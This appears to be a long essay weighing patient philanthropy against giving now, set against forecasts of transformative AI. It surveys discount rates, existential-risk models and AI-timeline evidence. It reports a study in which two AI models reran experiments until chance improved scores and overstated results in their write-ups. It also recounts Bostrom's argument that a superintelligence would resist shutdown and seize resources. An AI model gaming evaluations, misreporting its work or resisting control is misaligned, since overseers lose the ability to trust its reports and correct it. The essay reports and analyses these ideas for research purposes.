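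In *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* (2021), Dickens tried to infer the rate from how ordinary investors behave. Using returns in 16 countries since 1870, he found a median discount rate of 2.2% if η is 1 but −0.2% if η is 2. The theory also implies that spending should be perfectly correlated with investment returns, but the actual correlation was only 0.14. He concluded that the method doesn't work well, but noted that some donors may not need a precise figure. If a cause's other funders clearly discount the future more than a patient donor does, the cause may already be getting money too fast, in which case the patient donor should invest everything.

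The *Investing to give report* (2020) by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, considers whether a hypothetical member with $1 million should give it now or invest it in shares for ten years. It multiplies three factors rather than estimating a single rate: the growth of the money, the chance that the money would still go to excellent projects, and the change in how much good the best projects do per dollar. It estimates a 70% chance that investing would do more good than giving now. On average, investing would do nine times as much good, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to nearly 40 times. For donors who want to help people alive today, the chance was only 50% and the average 2.1 times.

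Investment growth explains only a small part of that ninefold advantage, since Founders Pledge expected shares to typically double in ten years before inflation. Most of it comes from experts' guesses about how much better donors will become at choosing projects, and many of the experts saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold improvement. The experts disagreed, and Founders Pledge acknowledged important weaknesses in the survey. Founders Pledge also excluded grants that build up resources for later, such as grants to persuade other people to invest, which it thought might do as well as shares. It did not confidently claim that investing beats giving, and said that its advice becomes less valid for budgets above $100 million. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (2021), by its researcher Sjir Hoeijmakers, later introduced a fund that opened with $1 million.

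### Whether the money would survive

A fund that waits for centuries may lose its money to expropriation, which is seizure by a government or someone else. It may also lose its purpose through value drift, in which later trustees' aims change and they use the money for something its founder didn't intend. Trammell made what he called a cursory survey of institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last and had clear values. They typically kept to their purpose for about 200 years, from which he derived a combined rate of expropriation and value drift of 0.5% a year. Medieval religious orders, for example, often took vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Reformers then broke away to restore the original ideals, but the money stayed with the old order.

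Rates differ greatly between kinds of donor. Dickens used surveys of people in the effective altruism movement to estimate that about 10% of individuals stop giving each year. At that rate, an individual gains nothing by saving alone, because the chance of never giving the money away exceeds any likely return. The case for patience therefore depends on saving through institutions, and on Trammell's figure being roughly right for new institutions.

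Trammell replies that uncertainty about the failure rate helps the saver. A fund that faces a 1% chance of failure every year has only a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. But if the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance is about 50%, because the fund is certain to survive if the risk is zero. Howie Lempel, who took part in the interview, pointed out that the luckiest funds would also be the richest, so their extra dollars would matter less. Trammell agreed and said his model allows for this.

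The growth of patient funds may itself put them at risk. Trammell's reasoning implies that they will come to own a growing share of the world, and governments may not tolerate that. As he remembers it, Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs came to own well over 10% of the economy in Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and over 20% in places, before expropriation and the First World War ended most of them. He suggests dividing the money among many funds and spending some of it on legal protection. Lempel objected that past examples are weak evidence about funds that large, and Wiblin objected that people alive at the time might want to spend the money on themselves. Trammell conceded that this would raise the discount rate and favour giving sooner.

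The law already restricts patient giving. Private foundations in the United States must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, so a foundation earning a 5% return would never grow. Trammell thinks that charitable trusts in the United States, Britain and most of the English-speaking world can avoid such rules, though he notes that a failed proposal to impose one on British trusts could return. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies, and thinks it almost certain that countries like England would ban it if patient funds grew as large as their supporters expect.

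### Whether poor people would do better with the money now

A common objection to waiting is that incomes in some poor regions are catching up with those in richer ones and growing faster than investments do, because people there can't borrow enough to pay for all their profitable projects. Money given to them now may then earn more than it would in a fund. Trammell takes this seriously as a reason to give now instead of in a few years. But he argues that countries can't outgrow the world economy forever, so the objection doesn't show that giving now is better than giving in a few centuries.

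Bouchard's "rational preference argument" goes further. Suppose that a philanthropist has $10 billion. If poor people receive it today and invest it at 7%, their descendants will have $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. If the philanthropist invests it at the same rate and hands it over then, the descendants will have the same amount, but nobody will have had the choice of spending it sooner. Poor people may well prefer to buy food or medicine, and Bouchard thinks they would usually be right to. On this argument, investing first only appears to do more good because the growth is credited to the philanthropist.

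Trammell answers that a donor should do what is best for recipients and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would choose to be. Recipients who spend most of the money leave little for those born later, who have no say in the decision. Another commenter on the post argued similarly that if the people whom money can help most live three generations from now, the donor should save it for them. Bouchard replied that both the present generation and the next would prefer to have the money. The two sides disagree about whether a donor should override the wishes of living people for the sake of those not yet born. For a donor who aims to help people alive today, Bouchard's argument seems right.

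Bouchard's second argument compares the number of lives the money would save now and in a hundred years. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 a life, $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million people now. In a hundred years the fund would hold $8.68 trillion, but if the poorest countries were by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million. The fund would then save 1.16 million people, 36% fewer.

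This result depends on stopping after a century. While the poorest countries catch up, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund grows. Afterwards it should rise roughly in line with world income, which Bouchard assumes will grow at 2%. On these numbers, the fund would overtake immediate giving about ten years later. With a 5.2% return, it would take until about year 170, or year 200 if there were also a 0.5% chance each year of losing the money. These estimates assume there will still be enough deaths to prevent. In his reply to Bouchard, Trammell says his own argument implies that there is probably some future date when giving will do more good than it does now, and that this date need not be a hundred years away.

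Bouchard also objects that nobody can justify a failure rate of 0.5% for a fund over several centuries rather than 0.05% or 5%, and would stop an argument that depends on such a number, or at least proceed with great caution. Trammell has tried to weigh these uncertainties and thinks they probably don't outweigh the case from impatience, though he says they might. Dickens gives a reason to make such estimates anyway. Any rate of spending implies some discount rate, so a donor who refuses to estimate one is still relying on one. Bouchard's objection is a better reason not to be confident in a plan to wait for centuries than it is to spend now.

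### What the case leaves out about existential risk

A recent EA Forum post, *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, defends waiting with a much simpler model, in which a donor gives cash to the world's poorest people and η is 1. In this model, waiting does more good as long as the donor's money grows faster than the recipients' incomes. Global shares have returned about 5.2% a year after inflation over the past 125 years, while the 10th percentile of world income has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years. After fifty years at these rates, the same donation would be about 3.5 times as large relative to the recipients' incomes.

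The post's author acknowledges in the comments that GiveWell sometimes uses a value of 1.59 for η, which measures how quickly extra money matters less as people grow richer. With that value, there is a best date to give, and waiting past it makes the donation do less good. Even before that date, a small donation gains only about 1% a year from waiting, and a 1% yearly risk of losing the money would cancel that gain. The case for saving to help the poor is much weaker than the gap between 5.2% and 2.62% suggests.

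The post's author also concedes that there is "no simple model or empirical finding" for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. Without one, a donor to AI safety can't make the comparison that the post makes for cash transfers. Trammell admits that if a project depends on skilled workers whose pay rises faster than investments do, donors should hire them now. That could apply to AI safety research, where spending goes largely to skilled workers' pay.

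Even someone who wants to influence the distant future may have reason to spend now. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on…*, another EA Forum post, tentatively recommends that longtermists spend rather than save at current levels of funding, whether or not they think the coming decades are critical. Surprisingly, its author is slightly more inclined to recommend saving to those who do.

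Trammell's own guess in 2020 was that the present isn't important enough to justify spending a lot now. He thought that advanced AI could strengthen the case for saving by raising returns, making property more secure or helping institutions keep their original values. But AI could also cause a catastrophe, or make everyone so rich that a later philanthropist has nothing to do. On balance, he agreed that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending".

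## The view that AI makes the coming years decisive

Trammell made an exception to his advice for anyone who expects transformative AI soon. People who think AI makes the coming years decisive believe this exception now covers every donor who cares about the long run. They think AI more capable than humans could arrive within a few years or decades and would settle much of the rest of history, and that people alive today can still affect how it turns out. Critics dispute all of this, and the evidence about when such AI will arrive has changed a great deal since MacAskill and Trammell debated the question in 2020.

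### Why superintelligence could settle the future

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Those machines could then design even better ones. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

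Yudkowsky and Bostrom doubted that a superintelligent machine would be docile. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be more benevolent. Whatever its goal, a machine would also have reason to stay switched on, protect that goal from change and acquire resources, because these would help it succeed. If it improved fast enough, it might be able to dominate the world before anyone built a rival. Yudkowsky had warned in 2008 that an AI could go very suddenly from seeming harmless to being beyond control, in which case its makers might not get a second try.

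Bostrom expresses the speed of this process as the effort going into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. The effort grows slowly while people supply it. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement increases the effort, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises even faster.

If this view is right, work on giving AI the right goals may be very valuable before the first superintelligence exists and almost worthless afterwards. A richer donor in the next century could not make up for a failure to do that work in time.

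In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He defines an existential catastrophe as anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a permanent dystopia or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He puts the risk from misaligned AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each, and from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000. Smaller and unforeseen risks make up the rest.

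The evidence behind these figures varies a great deal. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk per century can't plausibly be large. For AI, Ord starts from the expert view that AI has roughly an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century, and says nobody should be shocked if such systems then took the future from us. His 1 in 10 therefore implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. He warns that any of his figures could easily be off by a factor of three, which for AI gives a range of 1 in 30 to 3 in 10.

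Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* (2021) depends less on any one machine seizing control. Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, starts, like MacAskill, from the point that present economic growth can't last. He argues that the steady growth of recent generations must end in stagnation, collapse or acceleration, so expecting it to continue is not a modest forecast. He adds that every view of the long-run future is strange. Even someone who thinks settling the galaxy will take 100,000 years must believe that we live in the first tiny fraction of a history lasting billions of years.

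In Karnofsky's account, the acceleration would come from AI that can do everything people now do to advance science and technology. In the past, new ideas produced more resources, which supported more people, who had more ideas. That loop weakened when people stopped having more children as they got richer, and it would return if factories could produce researchers in the form of computers. Karnofsky also expects that people could eventually run minds as software. Values could then become locked in, because people in a software society need not age or die, and whoever controlled the computers could keep that society unchanged for a very long time.

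Karnofsky put the chance of AI this powerful at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He drew heavily on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, which estimated the computation needed to train such a system by comparison with the human brain. He ended with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action, because he thought people did not yet know which actions would help and that hasty ones might do harm. In MacAskill's terms, he was confident that the century could be pivotal but much less sure that people then knew enough to be influential.

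### Whether a high risk is enough

Ord's one in six sounds like a strong reason to act now, but Thorstad, the philosopher whom Bouchard cites on the legality of patient funds, argues that a high risk can count against acting. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), he starts with a simple model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. The expected value of the future is then

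v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth. Suppose that somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and the ones that may follow. Multiplying them gives

gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

If the risk is the same in every later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one century. Humanity might have billions of years ahead of it, but under a constant risk people will almost certainly not survive to enjoy them.

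The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for a while and then falls to 0.01%. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%.

| How long the dangerous period lasts | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| One century | 200 |
| Ten centuries | 27 |
| Twenty centuries | 3 |
| Fifty centuries | 0.1 |
| For ever | 0.1 |

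A time of perils therefore makes the present decisive only if it is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad also models later centuries as better than ours. If a century's value grows with the square of its number, counting from the present, the same cut in risk is worth 4.5 present centuries even at a constant 20% risk. But here too the gain shrinks as the assumed risk rises, so people who think the risk is higher have less reason to reduce it.

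Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting risk to fall, such as growing wisdom or settlements on other planets. People who worry about AI have a better reason, because in Bostrom's picture the arrival of superintelligence could both create the danger and end it. A superintelligence with good aims, or a world government that controlled one, could stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon for as long as it lasted. If the aims were bad, the outcome would be just as permanent. This answers Thorstad only if such a system is likely to come soon and could hold the risk near zero for thousands of centuries, which is a much stronger claim than Ord's 1 in 10 estimate.

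A donor doesn't have to be sure that the dangerous period will be short, though. If there is a 1% chance that it lasts one century and a 99% chance that the risk never falls, the cut in the table is worth about 2.1 centuries in expectation, some twenty times what it would be worth if the risk were certain never to fall. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that AI, or something else, will soon make the world safe. Under Thorstad's model, the dispute is then about how likely that possibility is, rather than how dangerous this century is.

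### MacAskill's change of mind

In 2020, MacAskill thought AGI was unlikely within a decade or so. By his March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the idea that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years, with an intelligence explosion soon afterwards. Wiblin, interviewing him again, asked what had become of the hinge-of-history argument.

MacAskill answered by contrasting two ways of forecasting. The "outside view" starts from broad base rates. On this view, nobody should expect to live at the crucial moment, and technology will probably keep advancing at the steady pace it has held for a century. The "inside view" starts from how the process being forecast works. In early 2020, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that it was about to change the world, even though broad trends did not suggest it.

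MacAskill had been informally checking which approach predicted better, and concluded that the inside view had. It did better on the pandemic and the arrival of a vaccine, on solar power and on AI, and some people who reasoned this way had bet their own money and far outperformed the market. He wishes he had kept score more formally, and his informal record is weak evidence. The cases he remembers are ones in which something dramatic happened, and a fair tally would also include dramatic predictions that failed. The forecasters who impressed him also came largely from his own community, and he had warned in 2019 that it had a motive for overstating danger.

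He also had direct evidence about AI that did not exist when he first wrote. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability an intelligence explosion depends on, and researchers had documented how fast computing power and algorithmic efficiency were growing.

MacAskill's most specific argument is about the next five to ten years. Companies are taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to quite a large one, which he calls "a one-time change", and he argues that progress towards AGI should be faster during that change than in any other decade. He and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that it can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before developers run into limits such as the supply of electric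 power. At that pace, they would reach those limits in about six years.

The debate in 2020 had lacked a reason of this kind. Rapid growth and life on a single planet may describe the 2120s as well as the 2020s, but an investment boom that has to end gives a reason to focus on a particular decade, which Trammell thought any case for heavy spending today must do. The argument is also awkward for people who expect AGI soon, because if the boom ends without producing it, progress should slow and AGI could still be a long way off.

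This is the kind of evidence that MacAskill had said was missing, though it doesn't refute his arithmetic about priors. Ord had replied to that arithmetic with a prior that gives early centuries much better odds. MacAskill has also changed his mind about what early work can achieve. He attended seminars for Bostrom's book in 2012 and 2013, found them frustrating and expected little from them, but now thinks the book's ideas have been enormously influential.

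### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They start from the growth of research effort, which is less than 5% a year for humans worldwide. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers of a given ability can grow about 25-fold a year. This adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research, but once AI does as much as people, the total grows at roughly the AI rate.

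They then allow for diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and many researchers working at once duplicate each other's efforts. With both effects in the model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI matches humans only after the largest training runs have stopped growing, but research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten million-fold over the decade. That is enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

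In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which underlies such forecasts. He points out that keeping the density of computer chips growing at its historical rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that one slow stage can hold up a whole process however fast the others become, and that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess. He thinks such a dramatic claim needs far better evidence than its advocates have given.

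The century-in-a-decade argument holds up against some of these objections. MacAskill and Moorhouse build the growing difficulty of research into their model, and their estimate of 25-fold growth counts AI workers at a fixed level of ability. Twice as many computers can run twice as many of these workers, even if none becomes more capable. They respond to the objection about slow stages of research by noting that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials took as long as ever. To allow for experiments and equipment, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth they project.

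Thorstad's criticism is stronger against the fastest scenario, in which AI improves its own software without new chips. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but the next achieves only a 1.5-fold gain, the acceleration ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even. In the interview, MacAskill attributes the same estimate to his colleague Davidson, and says the case for explosive growth is stronger once robots can build factories that build more robots. Two factories make twice as much as one, so growth accelerates if the AIs they produce make the next factories even slightly better.

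All these projections assume that AI will come to match human researchers in every field. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the best technical objection is that this could be very far off, with AI superb at mathematics while the rest of science still depends on people. He finds it more plausible that societies will choose to go slower. Even without a world government, countries have refrained from cloning people, and China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for producing genetically engineered babies. But MacAskill thinks pressure to go ahead would build as the technology became cheap enough for many countries to use.

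MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could leave some of the resulting problems to the superintelligent systems that are supposed to follow. They worry about the others because human institutions would not speed up along with technology. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

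Some dangers, such as new biological weapons, could also arrive before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust. Some solutions work only if people adopt them early. Rival countries or companies may agree to share power, or to follow rules for claiming resources in space, while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries now, and to remove the bureaucratic obstacles that would keep governments from using good AI advice when they need it. On this account, the years before the intelligence explosion are influential because some options will be lost during it.

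### How near it looks at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of progress towards AI that can do research comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed a doubling time of seven months, and expected AI to be able to do month-long tasks in three to six years. At the newer pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of about 170 hours in less than ten months.

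Such extrapolations need care. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI was close to what METR had assumed.

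The tasks behind the headline figure also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easier to train models on them. The models did worse on the work in METR's update that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

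Records from real workplaces show a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on the work their staff give to AI. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. In Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six models that the research group Epoch AI tried on its own everyday work met the standard it sets for employees.

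Epoch AI also tested whether AI can do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training a model. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably memorised the human method still fell short of it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

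A month later, METR published evidence that points towards shorter timelines. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the speed-up is probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the case that matters most for whether the acceleration will continue.

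Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger rise in researchers' productivity. Better models come from better software and more computing power, so if only software has sped up, it must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Because the easy discoveries are made first, Cotra guesses that labour is now about ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of twelve. She calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the gains compound.

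Her results are compatible with Epoch AI's. An engineer whose AI writes and tests code in minutes can work many times faster, even if the AI cannot run a project alone and the engineer still chooses which ideas to pursue. But the arguments of Bostrom, Karnofsky and MacAskill are about AI that replaces the researcher. While people still have to choose the direction, their judgement may limit how fast research goes.

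OpenAI has released separate evidence of acceleration. It measured how well 13 of its models, going back to 2022, predict a fixed sample of its own code before any specialised training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. The measure covers one company and one kind of text, but it doesn't depend on estimates of how long tasks take people.

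Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities (AGI) within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, sees a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, but they also work for a company that gains when people believe AGI is close.

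MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, don't share his views. In a 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is higher than either, partly because he counts catastrophes that leave survivors.

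The same forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. Even forecasters who expected fast progress have been surprised by it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. In March she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because one model had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours, on its new tasks, is close to her original prediction.

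## The view that donors should invest until AI can do most of the work

MacAskill and Davidson advise large donors to wait, even though they expect AGI soon and donors would seem to have good reason to spend before AI settles much of the future. In a podcast episode that Forethought released on 30 July 2026, they argue that a rich donor should keep most of the money invested and spend it during the intelligence explosion, when AI can do work that charities now have to hire people for. MacAskill returned to the subject in October with his colleague Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

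The argument is still at an early stage, and Forethought describes the July episode as an informal conversation about unfinished research. Forethought also showed a written draft to a few people, including staff at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. The draft's best-known figure became public because Manifund quoted it to disagree with it. In late November 2026, none of the newest papers on Forethought's website was about when to give.

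### Ten to a hundred times the money

MacAskill and Davidson think that someone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum. A tenfold gain over five years is a return of 58% a year, and a hundredfold gain is 151% a year. At the 5% a year that MacAskill assumed in 2020, the same gains would take 47 and 94 years.

Returns this high are possible only if AI changes what capital can do. At present a new machine usually needs someone to run it, so each extra machine earns less as workers run short. In a March 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Trammell discussed what happens when that limit disappears. Full automation would turn capital and labour into what economists call gross substitutes. Investors could then keep adding chips, robots and factories without running short of people, and they would receive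 a growing share of all income. In a January episode, Davidson and MacAskill had considered whether an automated physical economy could double every week before natural resources limited it.

The donor gains only if other investors have not already priced in the expected AI boom. MacAskill and Davidson say the market doesn't seem to have done so. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued the same from interest rates. People who expect to become far richer or die soon have little reason to save, so either belief should push rates up, but long-term rates were low. AI shares have risen a great deal since then, so less of the gain may be left. One reader of Manifund's reply objected that if such returns were easy to get, everyone able to follow the advice should set up a rival to the trading firm Jane Street.

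Part of the gain would also be illusory, for the same reason that MacAskill's 17,000-fold figure was misleading. If AI makes the world economy five times as large while a donor's money grows tenfold, the donor's share of the world's wealth only doubles.

### Why AGI need not be a deadline

Many people who expect AGI soon think they must spend their money before it arrives, because afterwards everyone may be dead, a superintelligence may have solved the problems that donors care about, or whoever controls it may have locked in their own values. MacAskill and Davidson reject AGI as a hard deadline and think that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion. Their view fits the argument of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that some of the largest problems will arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust with them. As long as property rights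 hold and AI labour is for sale, donors can pay for AI to work on those problems. The October episode also covers how donors might spend money after superintelligence exists.

The claim doesn't have to be certain to support waiting. A saved dollar does

R × p × q

times as much good as a dollar spent today, where R is the multiple that the investment returns, p is the chance that the money is still usable, and q is how much good each dollar then does compared with a dollar now. If R is 10 and there is only an even chance that money keeps its use, waiting is better as long as q is above one fifth.

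This calculation leaves out that p may depend on what donors do now. If grants made in 2027 lower the chance that AI escapes human control, they also raise the chance that later money has any use. That gives a donor who worries mainly about losing control of AI a strong reason to spend early.

MacAskill's own priorities make waiting more attractive. His *Better Futures* essays, which Forethought published in August 2025, are about improving the future if humanity survives, and the October episode also concentrates on challenges other than an AI takeover. A donor who thinks that futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, and that people will determine which one they get during or after the explosion, will expect to find much more worth funding later.

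There may be time during an intelligence explosion even for work on controlling AI. StationLM's *It's Crunch Time* summarises an interview in which Cotra sees a key choice in whether to turn AI labour towards safety and defence during the period when AI greatly speeds up research but isn't yet uncontrollable. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

### What AI labour would buy

A charity that receives ten times its budget has to find, train and manage many more staff, and the new recruits may be less suited to the work than the first. Large donors therefore run into steep diminishing returns. MacAskill and Davidson think that AI able to replace human workers would remove this limit, since a charity could spend the extra money on more copies of a worker that already does the job well. A 2024 column in the Taipei Times had similarly predicted that individuals or very small groups would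 be able to run large projects by directing AIs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI work of a given quality is also getting about ten times cheaper each year. If that continued for three years while a donor's money grew tenfold, the money would buy 10,000 times as much AI work of that quality. It would do less than 10,000 times as much good, because everyone else could buy the same work and the easiest questions would be answered first. Things that AI can't supply, such as political trust or time in a laboratory, might become more expensive by comparison.

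MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt to the new prices faster than large institutions do. One use of the money is what they call differential intellectual development, which means directing AI systems that do research towards the fields that most need to get ahead. Their examples include defence against biological weapons, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. They also list neglected fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

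The July episode also covers patents. A patent lets an inventor charge high prices for some years to recover the cost of research. If AI makes research cheap, buyers still pay the high price even though there is little cost to recover, and a donor might do better to pay for the invention and let anyone make it. MacAskill and Davidson also worry that only a small elite will have superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. Donors could pay for others to have access.

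Donors will find some of this work much easier to check than the rest. If AI researchers find a flaw in widely used software, an engineer can test whether it is real. A donor who orders a thousand papers on population ethics has no similar way to check them. A September 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast* discussed this problem, including whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. AI safety has the same problem. In a paper for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt separates experiments on alignment from conceptual work about what researchers are aiming for, and the conceptual work depends on judgement.

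The plan also assumes that AI companies will sell their best labour. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might earn more by using its computers for its own research. Even a donor with billions could then find little to buy.

### Five per cent before 2030

According to Manifund, MacAskill estimates in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. For someone with $10 billion, that is $500 million over about three and a half years, or roughly $150 million a year. American private foundations must pay out more than this each year, so the donor would have to keep the money personally or use something like a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no such requirement.

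MacAskill told Davidson that donors should still take the good opportunities they see now, which he put at "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year". He distinguishes three uses of a donor's money: grants the donor would have made anyway, investments that allow larger grants later, and spending now that will let the donor give more, faster and better at the crucial time. He thinks the last will often be best.

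Preparatory spending could include training grantmakers or founding an organisation that can grow quickly. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a 2025 paper for Forethought by Lizka Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, suggests collecting the data that useful AI tools will need, making such tools easier to adopt, and securing computing power for important research. A contract for computing power would also protect the donor if AI companies later stopped selling. Preparation is hard to distinguish from ordinary giving, though, because almost any grant to a young organisation helps it handle larger grants later.

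Trammell's spending model helps to show which part of the argument could justify a figure as low as 5%. Suppose a donor divides a sum between the years before the explosion and the explosion itself, that opportunities are equally good in both, and that saved money grows by a factor of R. If η measures how fast returns diminish, the best plan satisfies

money saved / money spent now = R^((1 − η)/η)

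| How fast returns diminish | Share to spend now if R is 10 | Share to spend now if R is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (η = 0.5) | 9% | 1% |
| Moderately (η = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Quickly (η = 2) | 76% | 91% |

High investment returns favour saving only when η is below 1. When η is 1 they make no difference, and when η is 2 they favour spending now, because the donor will later have so much money that each extra dollar does little.

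If η is 1, spending only 5% now makes sense if later opportunities are 19 times as good, after allowing for the chance that the money is useless by then. Even enormous investment returns can't make them 19 times as good, so the improvement has to come from AI labour. If AI removes the hiring limit, later dollars could do far more good, and their value would fall more slowly as the donor spends more. The case for 5% therefore depends more on how well AI can replace charity workers than on how much AI shares rise.

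### Holding the assets that pay when money is needed

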